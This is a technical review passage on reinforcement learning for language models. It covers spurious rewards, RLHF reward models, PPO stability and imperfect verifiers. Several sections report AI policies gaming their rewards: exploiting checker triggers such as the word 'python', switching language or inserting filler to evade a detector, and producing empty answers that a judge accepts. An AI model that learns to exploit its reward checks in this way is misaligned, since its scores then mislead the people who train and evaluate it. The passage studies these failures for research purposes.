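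In Qwen2.5-Math, this could strengthen one useful habit, reasoning in Python code that the model writes but does not run. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that code reasoning correlated with higher accuracy during training. A model whose most common habits were less useful would gain nothing from having them reinforced.

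Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose instead that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced any of the problems. On this view, RL with spurious rewards helps the model retrieve solutions it memorised in pretraining.

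To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and inverted rewards quickly damaged it. The partial-problem test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The arithmetic test is less decisive about why spurious rewards worked, because novelty is not the only difference between its long calculations and competition problems. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations.

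Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities. Its authors believe their training data don't overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen could still have memorised the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that it links to retrieving memorised answers. But it classes a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, and genuine learning would produce the same pattern.

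Formatting accounts for some of the gain too. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question, than without it. Much of the apparent improvement from RL only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team's follow-up, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training.

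All of these explanations attribute the gain to the starting model. An experiment on Qwen alone can therefore make a new reward or algorithm look effective when almost any update would have raised the score. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that several widely cited gains shrink or disappear when prompts, dataset versions and numbers of attempts are matched. They still consider RLVR effective, but conclude that the gains depend strongly on what the base model can already do.

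### Choosing where to start

If rare rewards cause runs with some seeds to fail, runs from weaker starting models should fail more often. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy with GRPO on mathematics problems and compared the results with those of supervised training alone and supervised training followed by RL.

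After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to 18%. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the results depended heavily on the seed. Some runs improved a great deal and others not at all, so the researchers trained with four seeds and reported the best, which makes the 18% a best-case figure. After about 10 billion tokens, this dependence disappeared, and RL alone matched the GSM8K accuracy of supervised training followed by RL.

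This fits the prediction about weak starting policies, but luck in finding the first reward doesn't fully explain it. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad seed had almost identical training rewards but different accuracy on new problems. The bad run had found rewards, but the researchers suspect it learned superficial patterns that did not carry over. The reward also included credit for formatting, which a model can earn without learning any mathematics, and this may have contributed.

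On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL improved every checkpoint by 5% to 10% but never caught up with supervised training, even after more pretraining. In a separate test on grade-school problems, sampling 64 answers per problem typically led to a similar peak performance as sampling 5, although the model learned more from each problem with the larger groups.

Supervised training before RL can provide the missing skills, but a higher score after supervised training does not always make a model a better starting point for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. Some models with better supervised scores did substantially worse after RL than models that had skipped supervised training. Supervised training on only short solutions could raise the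 supervised score, but it often led to a worse result after RL than training on solutions of varied length.

Two models with the same accuracy can give GRPO very different amounts to learn from. Suppose two models score 50%, but one always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves every problem half the time. In groups of eight answers to the same problem, the first model never produces a mix of right and wrong answers, so its advantages are all zero, while the second produces a mix 99% of the time. This may help explain why Kang and colleagues could predict the outcome of RL better from the chance of at least one success in many attempts than from the ordinary score. The model's loss on new reasoning examples was also a good predictor.

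The length of the supervised warm-up is therefore a hyperparameter of the whole procedure. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this length for a 2-billion-parameter model that has to click the right element in a screenshot. They first trained the model to imitate a larger model's successful clicks, then started GRPO, with the same RL settings, from either an early checkpoint or one whose accuracy had levelled off. Starting early raised average accuracy on three outside benchmarks by 5.4 points over the original model but lost a few points on the kind of screens used in training. Starting late preserved accuracy on those screens but barely improved the outside results.

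## Reward from human feedback

A game or simulator computes its reward by fixed rules, so the same behaviour always earns the same score. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, and the errors and chance effects of that training carry over into RL.

### From comparisons to a score

Raters read a prompt with two or more answers and choose the one they prefer. Their choices can differ from what the researchers wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarisers on up to 60,000 human labels. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on forum posts and 98% of the time on news articles. On the forum posts, raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspect some raters checked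 mainly for copying because it was quick.

Some comparisons are also harder to predict than others. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on comparisons of forum-post summaries. The smallest model agreed with the raters on 77% of comparisons in one batch and 51%, about chance, in another. Different models wrote the summaries in the two batches, so rater disagreement may explain only part of the gap. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that a Chinese reward model was more accurate than an English one. They attribute this to the data, because the two answers in a Chinese pair usually differed clearly in quality, while many English pairs were close.

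The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of one point means that raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means 88%. Developers usually take a copy of the supervised model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise

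$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The size of the differences in reward depends on the data. If raters choose one answer over another 95% of the time, the best-fitting difference is log 19, or 2.94. If they choose it 75% of the time, the difference is 1.10. Disagreement among raters therefore makes these differences smaller as well as less certain, so a KL penalty of fixed strength has more influence relative to the reward.

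Huang and colleagues trained each reward model with four seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds, and the last column gives the average rate of agreement with GPT-3.5 on the same pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on new comparisons | Mean score | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 2.11 ± 0.94 | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 72.6% |
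| 6.9B | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 76.7% |

The seed hardly affected accuracy but changed the mean score a lot, as one would expect if the training data don't fix the zero point. Much of this change is harmless. GRPO and RLOO compare answers to the same prompt, so a constant shift cancels. PPO's critic can learn the shift, although its estimates start out wrong if its initial weights don't already reflect it. The spread of the scores matters more because it determines how strongly the policy responds to them. For the 2.8B reward model, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36, which varied by 0.21 between seeds.

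### The KL penalty and the critic

Ziegler and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises the reward model's score after the KL penalty, whose strength is again $\beta$:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Only the ratio of the reward to the KL coefficient, $r/\beta$, matters, so a published coefficient is hard to reuse without knowing the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for forum posts. On a story-continuation task, they instead adjusted the coefficient during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, which removes much of the dependence on scale.

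When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy can be far from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$, if one answer scores half a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was under the reference model. Training normally stops long before the policy reaches the optimum, so the learning rate and the number of steps also determine how far it moves. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the optimum after 2 million sampled continuations, and more training largely closed it.

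The critic's initialization seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues started the critic from either the reward model or the supervised model, and both versions converged to similar results. Training was steadier when they trained the critic alone until its prediction error was near zero, then began updating the policy. Skipping supervised training of the policy was much more harmful, because PPO then severely damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

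### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers. As the policy changes during RL, it produces answers unlike those in the set, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. Training then makes these answers more likely, so the measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

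Measuring true quality at many points in training would require a great many human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and ran PPO against the proxies without a KL penalty. Writing $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they found that the gold score followed

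$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. They also studied best-of-n sampling, which samples $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

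The derivative of the RL formula is zero at $\log d = \alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1$, which is the best stopping point. In an invented example where $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20 and falls back to zero at 148. If the reward model is slightly worse, so that $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and a developer who still stopped at 20 would get 1.12. The best stopping point is thus quite sensitive to the quality of the reward model, but a moderate error in stopping loses only part of the gain.

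Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ and reached higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, only more slowly.

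The gold score followed a smooth curve whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, whereas results in robotics differed erratically between seeds. The closest parallel to this fault in the robotics experiments is the Swimmer robot that earned points by flailing. But the gold-score results come from GPT-3-era models, and they leave out raters' own mistakes because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth.

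Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study how the amount of comparison data limits the gain. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The gain in true reward was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation across model sizes, noisy labels and two ways of optimising. Taken at face value, it implies poor returns on data. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 12%, and the useful KL divergence grows by just 2.3.

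The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the reference policy instead of PPO, so they don't measure any instability in RL training. The KL figures may not apply to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach similar scores.

### Reward models that agree in testing

Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this measure can miss large differences between models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On forum-post summaries, the 25 models at the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation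 of only 0.8 points.

They next used each reward model to pick the best of 16 sampled outputs. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Some of this disagreement could be harmless, since several of the 16 outputs may be about equally good. More worryingly, reward models with other pretraining seeds gave the chosen outputs significantly lower scores. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed overrated the same outputs, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have hidden much of the problem. The gap remained in the largest models.

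As PPO trained a policy against one reward model, the 25 models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A policy therefore adapts to the quirks of the reward model that trained it, which makes that model's pretraining seed a hidden source of variation in the final result.

Zheng and colleagues found another limitation of test accuracy. Their reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

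If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time and used a larger one as the judge. When they selected the best of many sampled summaries, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the supervised model's output 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. In RL, single reward models often led to over-optimisation that the judge could detect, while ensembles with different pretraining seeds did so only at the smallest size.

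The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, so it probably shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles but showed more over-optimisation.

Ensembles did not fix mistakes that all their members shared. In the dialogue data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After RL against the ensemble, they appeared in roughly 50% of answers. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length and copied more from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models score borderline answers differently but may extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy moves far from the training data.

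More recent reward models also share biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers designed to isolate superficial features, such as verbosity. In the training data, these features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Fine-tuning on the pairs reduced the mismatch between model and human preferences by only 6.9%.

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and later methods aim for diversity with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles of LoRA adapters, several scoring layers on one shared model, and averages of the weights of separately trained reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the early LoRA and weight-averaging work varied only the fine-tuning stage. Their results suggest that many errors from a shared pretrained model will remain with such methods.

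### Four seeds of a complete pipeline

Errors in the reward model can determine whether an RLHF run succeeds, but researchers seldom repeat runs often enough to see how frequently this happens. Ziegler and colleagues attributed one policy's poor performance to "randomness in RL". They also reported considerable variation between runs but found it too expensive to repeat those that used human raters.

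Huang and colleagues could repeat the pipeline because they used existing comparisons. They reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising forum posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four seeds at each size. They used the same learning rate, 0.000003, for supervised training, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned the settings separately at each stage. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

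Two of the four 1B runs over-optimised. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and their summaries won less than 20% of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. Some summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. These two runs still earned a higher total reward, which is the objective PPO maximises. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model must have overrated the garbled text by enough to outweigh that penalty.

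The 1B reward models are an obvious possible cause of failure, because they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, less than chance. But the experiment increased the sizes of the policy and the reward model together, so it can't separate their effects. Each seed in the released models also has its own supervised model, reward model and policy, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure began in reward modelling or in PPO. Separating the two would require running PPO with several seeds against one fixed reward model.

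Huang and colleagues report no such failures among the eight larger runs. This supports the claim that one learning rate can work across model sizes without a search, at least on this task. However, there are too few runs to estimate the failure rate usefully. Two failures in four runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%, and no failures in eight runs are compatible with a rate as high as 37%.

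### Holding the policy back

Zheng and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent this kind of collapse, working mainly with 7-billion-parameter models on Chinese dialogue. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. Other measurements were more useful for detecting the collapse. The collapsing policy wrote longer answers, moved further from the supervised model, and had lower perplexity, meaning that it assigned higher probability to its own text.

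Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not help, although Engstrom and colleagues had found that reward scaling helped on simulated robots. Normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but the warning signs continued to rise, which suggests that clipping had only delayed the collapse. Only a KL divergence penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty because the entropy bonus depended heavily on its coefficient and on how it was implemented. Their full method, PPO-max, combines the penalty with reward normalisation, critic pretraining and several other measures, and remained stable for 10,000 steps.

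One paper used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and contrasts its results with Anthropic's earlier work, which used 0.001 and found no significant effect from the penalty. The fiftyfold difference in the coefficient and differences in the scale of the reward scores could each explain part of this disagreement.

Gao and colleagues' results are compatible with the recommendation, although they seem to contradict it. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle at an earlier point, much as stopping sooner would have done. But a penalty with this effect would also make a run of fixed length look more stable, because the policy would never reach the region where the reward model fails. Together, the two findings suggest that the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model without making its scores more reliable. Gao and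 colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and Zheng and colleagues tuned for stability more than for the quality of the final answers.

### Dropout, the last token and a wrong sign

Huang and colleagues list over 20 implementation details, one of which is that they disable dropout throughout because it can interfere with PPO. Dropout is a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same weights can give the same token different probabilities in two successive calculations. If a token had probability 0.10 in one pass and 0.13 in the next, its importance ratio would be 1.3 before any update, already outside PPO's usual clipping range. The KL penalty would also be unreliable, since it would register a difference where the policy had not changed.

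The second detail is where to read the score. A reward model can output a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of an answer. The other numbers are not valid scores, and they are almost always negative. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the outputs along a summary run from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the end-of-text token. A program that reads the score one or two positions too early will train the policy on the wrong number.

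An answer that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score. It is usually given a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages answers that never stop. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, −1 can be a severe penalty with one reward model and better than the score for a finished answer with another. For one forum post, a 6.9B reward model gave the supervised model's finished summary −3.4, so leaving that summary unfinished would have earned a higher reward. Huang and colleagues found that their trained policies did learn to finish their summaries, but warn that the common practice of using the end-of-text token as padding can prevent this, because supervised training ignores padding and the model then never learns to stop.

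Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what raters liked least. The bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals cancelled for that term, so the penalty still kept the text fluent. Without the second reversal, the policy would also have been rewarded for moving away from natural language, and the text would probably have become incoherent. Instead, the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad". PPO was working as intended on the wrong objective, so the run could look stable to anyone who did not read the output.

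## Reward from automatic checks, compared with human feedback

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name and applied the method to school and competition mathematics and to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Lambert recalls in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that the original plan was to call it RL with ground truth rewards. The final name is broader because it also covers tasks such as coding, where a program can test an answer even though many different answers are correct.

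Lambert says that most RLVR setups leave out the reward model because language models resist over-optimisation on tasks with verifiable rewards. Experiments with faulty checkers support that resistance for some kinds of error and contradict it for others.

### How the checks work and fail

In mathematics, the prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box. The verifier uses a text-matching rule to find the box, then compares its contents with a reference answer. A plain text comparison would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, so better verifiers test whether the two expressions are mathematically equal.

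Finding the final answer in a model's output can be as hard as comparing it with the correct one. When Lambert and colleagues tested models on MATH, many answers ignored the requested format, so the researchers searched for the answer in three ways. This sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points over a single rule. In training, a stricter rule would give no reward to correct answers in the wrong format.

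For code, the verifier runs the model's program on unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. The program usually has to pass every test to earn a reward of 1, although some setups give partial credit. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a program that only stored those three outputs would pass.

Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and unit tests by accepting wrong programs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Giving HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many unit tests lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. On a sample of SWE-bench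 Verified, which consists of real software bugs, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks.

The reward also depends on how the checker is configured. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. Two teams could therefore report the same reward, "1 if the answer matches", but train on quite different signals. Researchers found the same sensitivity to implementation details in PPO programs for simulated robots.

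Developers often use another language model as a judge when no simple rule can compare answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

### What random errors do

Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly with probability $p$. The checker accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a fraction $g$ of correct ones (false negatives). The errors are random, meaning that nothing else about the answer affects them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker in this way. A correct answer then earns 1 with probability $1-g$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, so the average reward is

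$$p(1-g) + (1-p)f = f + p(1-f-g).$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, a policy that is always wrong earns 0.1 on average and one that is always right earns 0.8, so the slope is 0.7. A more accurate policy earns more as long as $f + g$ is below 1. At exactly 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and above 1, wrong answers earn more. The slope is 0.50 for the language-model judge above and 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

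GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by

$$\frac{1-f-g}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = f + p(1-f-g),$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the checker accepts. This treats the group as large, but it explains why two checkers with the same slope can differ in usefulness. Take a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time. With $f = 0.3$ and no false negatives, the checker accepts 37 answers in 100, and 27 of them are wrong. With $g = 0.3$ and no false positives, it accepts only seven, all of them correct. The difference in advantage is 1.45 in the first case and 2.74 in the second. For a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the two figures swap, so false positives should do the most harm on hard problems.

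Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping verdicts at random, with five seeds per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Slope | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
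| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts, and false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same slope. Rad and colleagues also argue that random errors change only the speed of learning, so noisy and clean runs should eventually reach the same accuracy. Their runs can't confirm this because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when large differences remained. With a KL penalty, however, their theory predicts that the final accuracy does depend on the noise.

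### How much noise is tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training still worked well when some test results were wrong. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for the whole group of answers to a prompt. Without inversion, the average validation reward late in training was 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by two points. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

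These small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, even with several seeds. The validation set also has only 90 problems, so one point is about one problem.

The pattern of errors mattered as well as the rate. At 10% noise, inverting whole groups gave a best reward of 0.891, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Inverting the results of individual answers gave 0.864, although that figure comes from only two seeds. Plesner and colleagues explain that inverting a whole group reverses every advantage, so on average the update keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2f$, where $f$ is the fraction of groups inverted. At 10% noise, this is 0.8. Individual errors also distort the group's mean and standard deviation. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, inverting all of them leaves eight equal rewards and no update,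 but inverting one gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65.

Results also vary between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were inverted. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although the slope of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers and reached the opposite conclusion. They started with the supposedly incorrect labels from the work on spurious rewards, which were answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. They found that eight of the first 20 they checked were correct, and a full check removed 16.4% of the dataset. After training on the remaining labels, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after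 training on clean data, no better than when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from human errors. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original version gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected one.

The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. With 10% wrong labels, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points, which would fit within the uncertainty of the Python experiment. The larger losses came at higher rates and from a different kind of error. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer and rejects the correct one every time the question appears, whereas a random flip may reward a wrong answer once and penalise it the next time. For a question with a wrong label, $g$ is 1, so the slope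 is zero or negative even if the average slope over the dataset is well above zero. Labels drawn from the model's own mistakes are particularly harmful because the model already tends to give those answers.

This difference also limits how much changes to the algorithm can help. Cai and colleagues developed two corrections to GRPO based on the checker's error rates, and both improved results with artificial and real checker noise. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections and four other modified algorithms on data where half the labels were wrong. None clearly beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data.

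### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation above does not apply if errors depend on what the answer contains. Suppose a checker accepts every answer with a particular phrase, and 2% of wrong answers initially include it. The false-positive rate starts at 0.02, but it rises during training because the phrase is rewarded every time and so becomes more common. Random errors would not cause this rise, because no behaviour reliably triggers them.

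Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could compute every correct answer, so they could track true accuracy while training on a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

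"Certainly" and "python" both earned the full reward, but a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. With "python", it learned to write imitation code and invent the output instead of working through the arithmetic step by step. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by taking answers that already contained the trigger before training and averaging their true advantages. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive average caused accuracy to level off early. Rare triggers with a negative average usually disappeared.

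A lower initial error rate could produce a worse result. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halved the range of accepted errors but did more harm, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

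Systematic false negatives were less dangerous because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected all answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. If a checker rejected every answer in some subject, the model could not avoid the rejections and would learn nothing in that subject.

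Occasionally using a perfect checker helped, but how often it was needed depended on the error. Using it every 10 steps mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, while preventing collapse required using it every second step.

The researchers planted the triggers in these experiments, but policies also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe runs on MATH with a language-model judge in which five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly because the policy discovered that the judge accepted empty answers. In this setting, whether a run finds the loophole depends on chance, so a weakness in the checker causes variation between seeds. In another experiment, however, incomplete Python tests raised the training reward without lowering accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

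A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't fully predict how it will behave in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of a run. They report that one checker far more accurate than the standard rules improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Prompts that teach nothing

Even a perfect checker has a cost, because a reward of 1 or 0 says nothing about which of two wrong answers is closer to being right. GRPO therefore needs a mixed group, with both correct and wrong answers. For $G$ independent answers, the chance of one is

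$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same figures apply at $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.9$, where wrong answers are the rare ones. Larger groups help with difficult prompts. At $p = 0.01$, going from 8 to 64 answers makes a mixed group about six times as likely but takes eight times as much compute. This problem rarely arises with a reward model, which seldom gives two answers exactly the same score.

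A faulty checker can give mixed verdicts to a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If the policy never solves a problem but the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, 57% of groups of eight will contain both verdicts. When the errors are random, the resulting updates cancel out on average and only add noise, but when the errors are exploitable, the policy learns to produce whatever triggers them.

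Mixed groups also differ in how much they help. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with a perfect checker, accuracy $p$ on a prompt improves at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. Progress is fastest at $p = 0.5$, about 5 times slower at 0.1, and about 130 times slower at 0.01.

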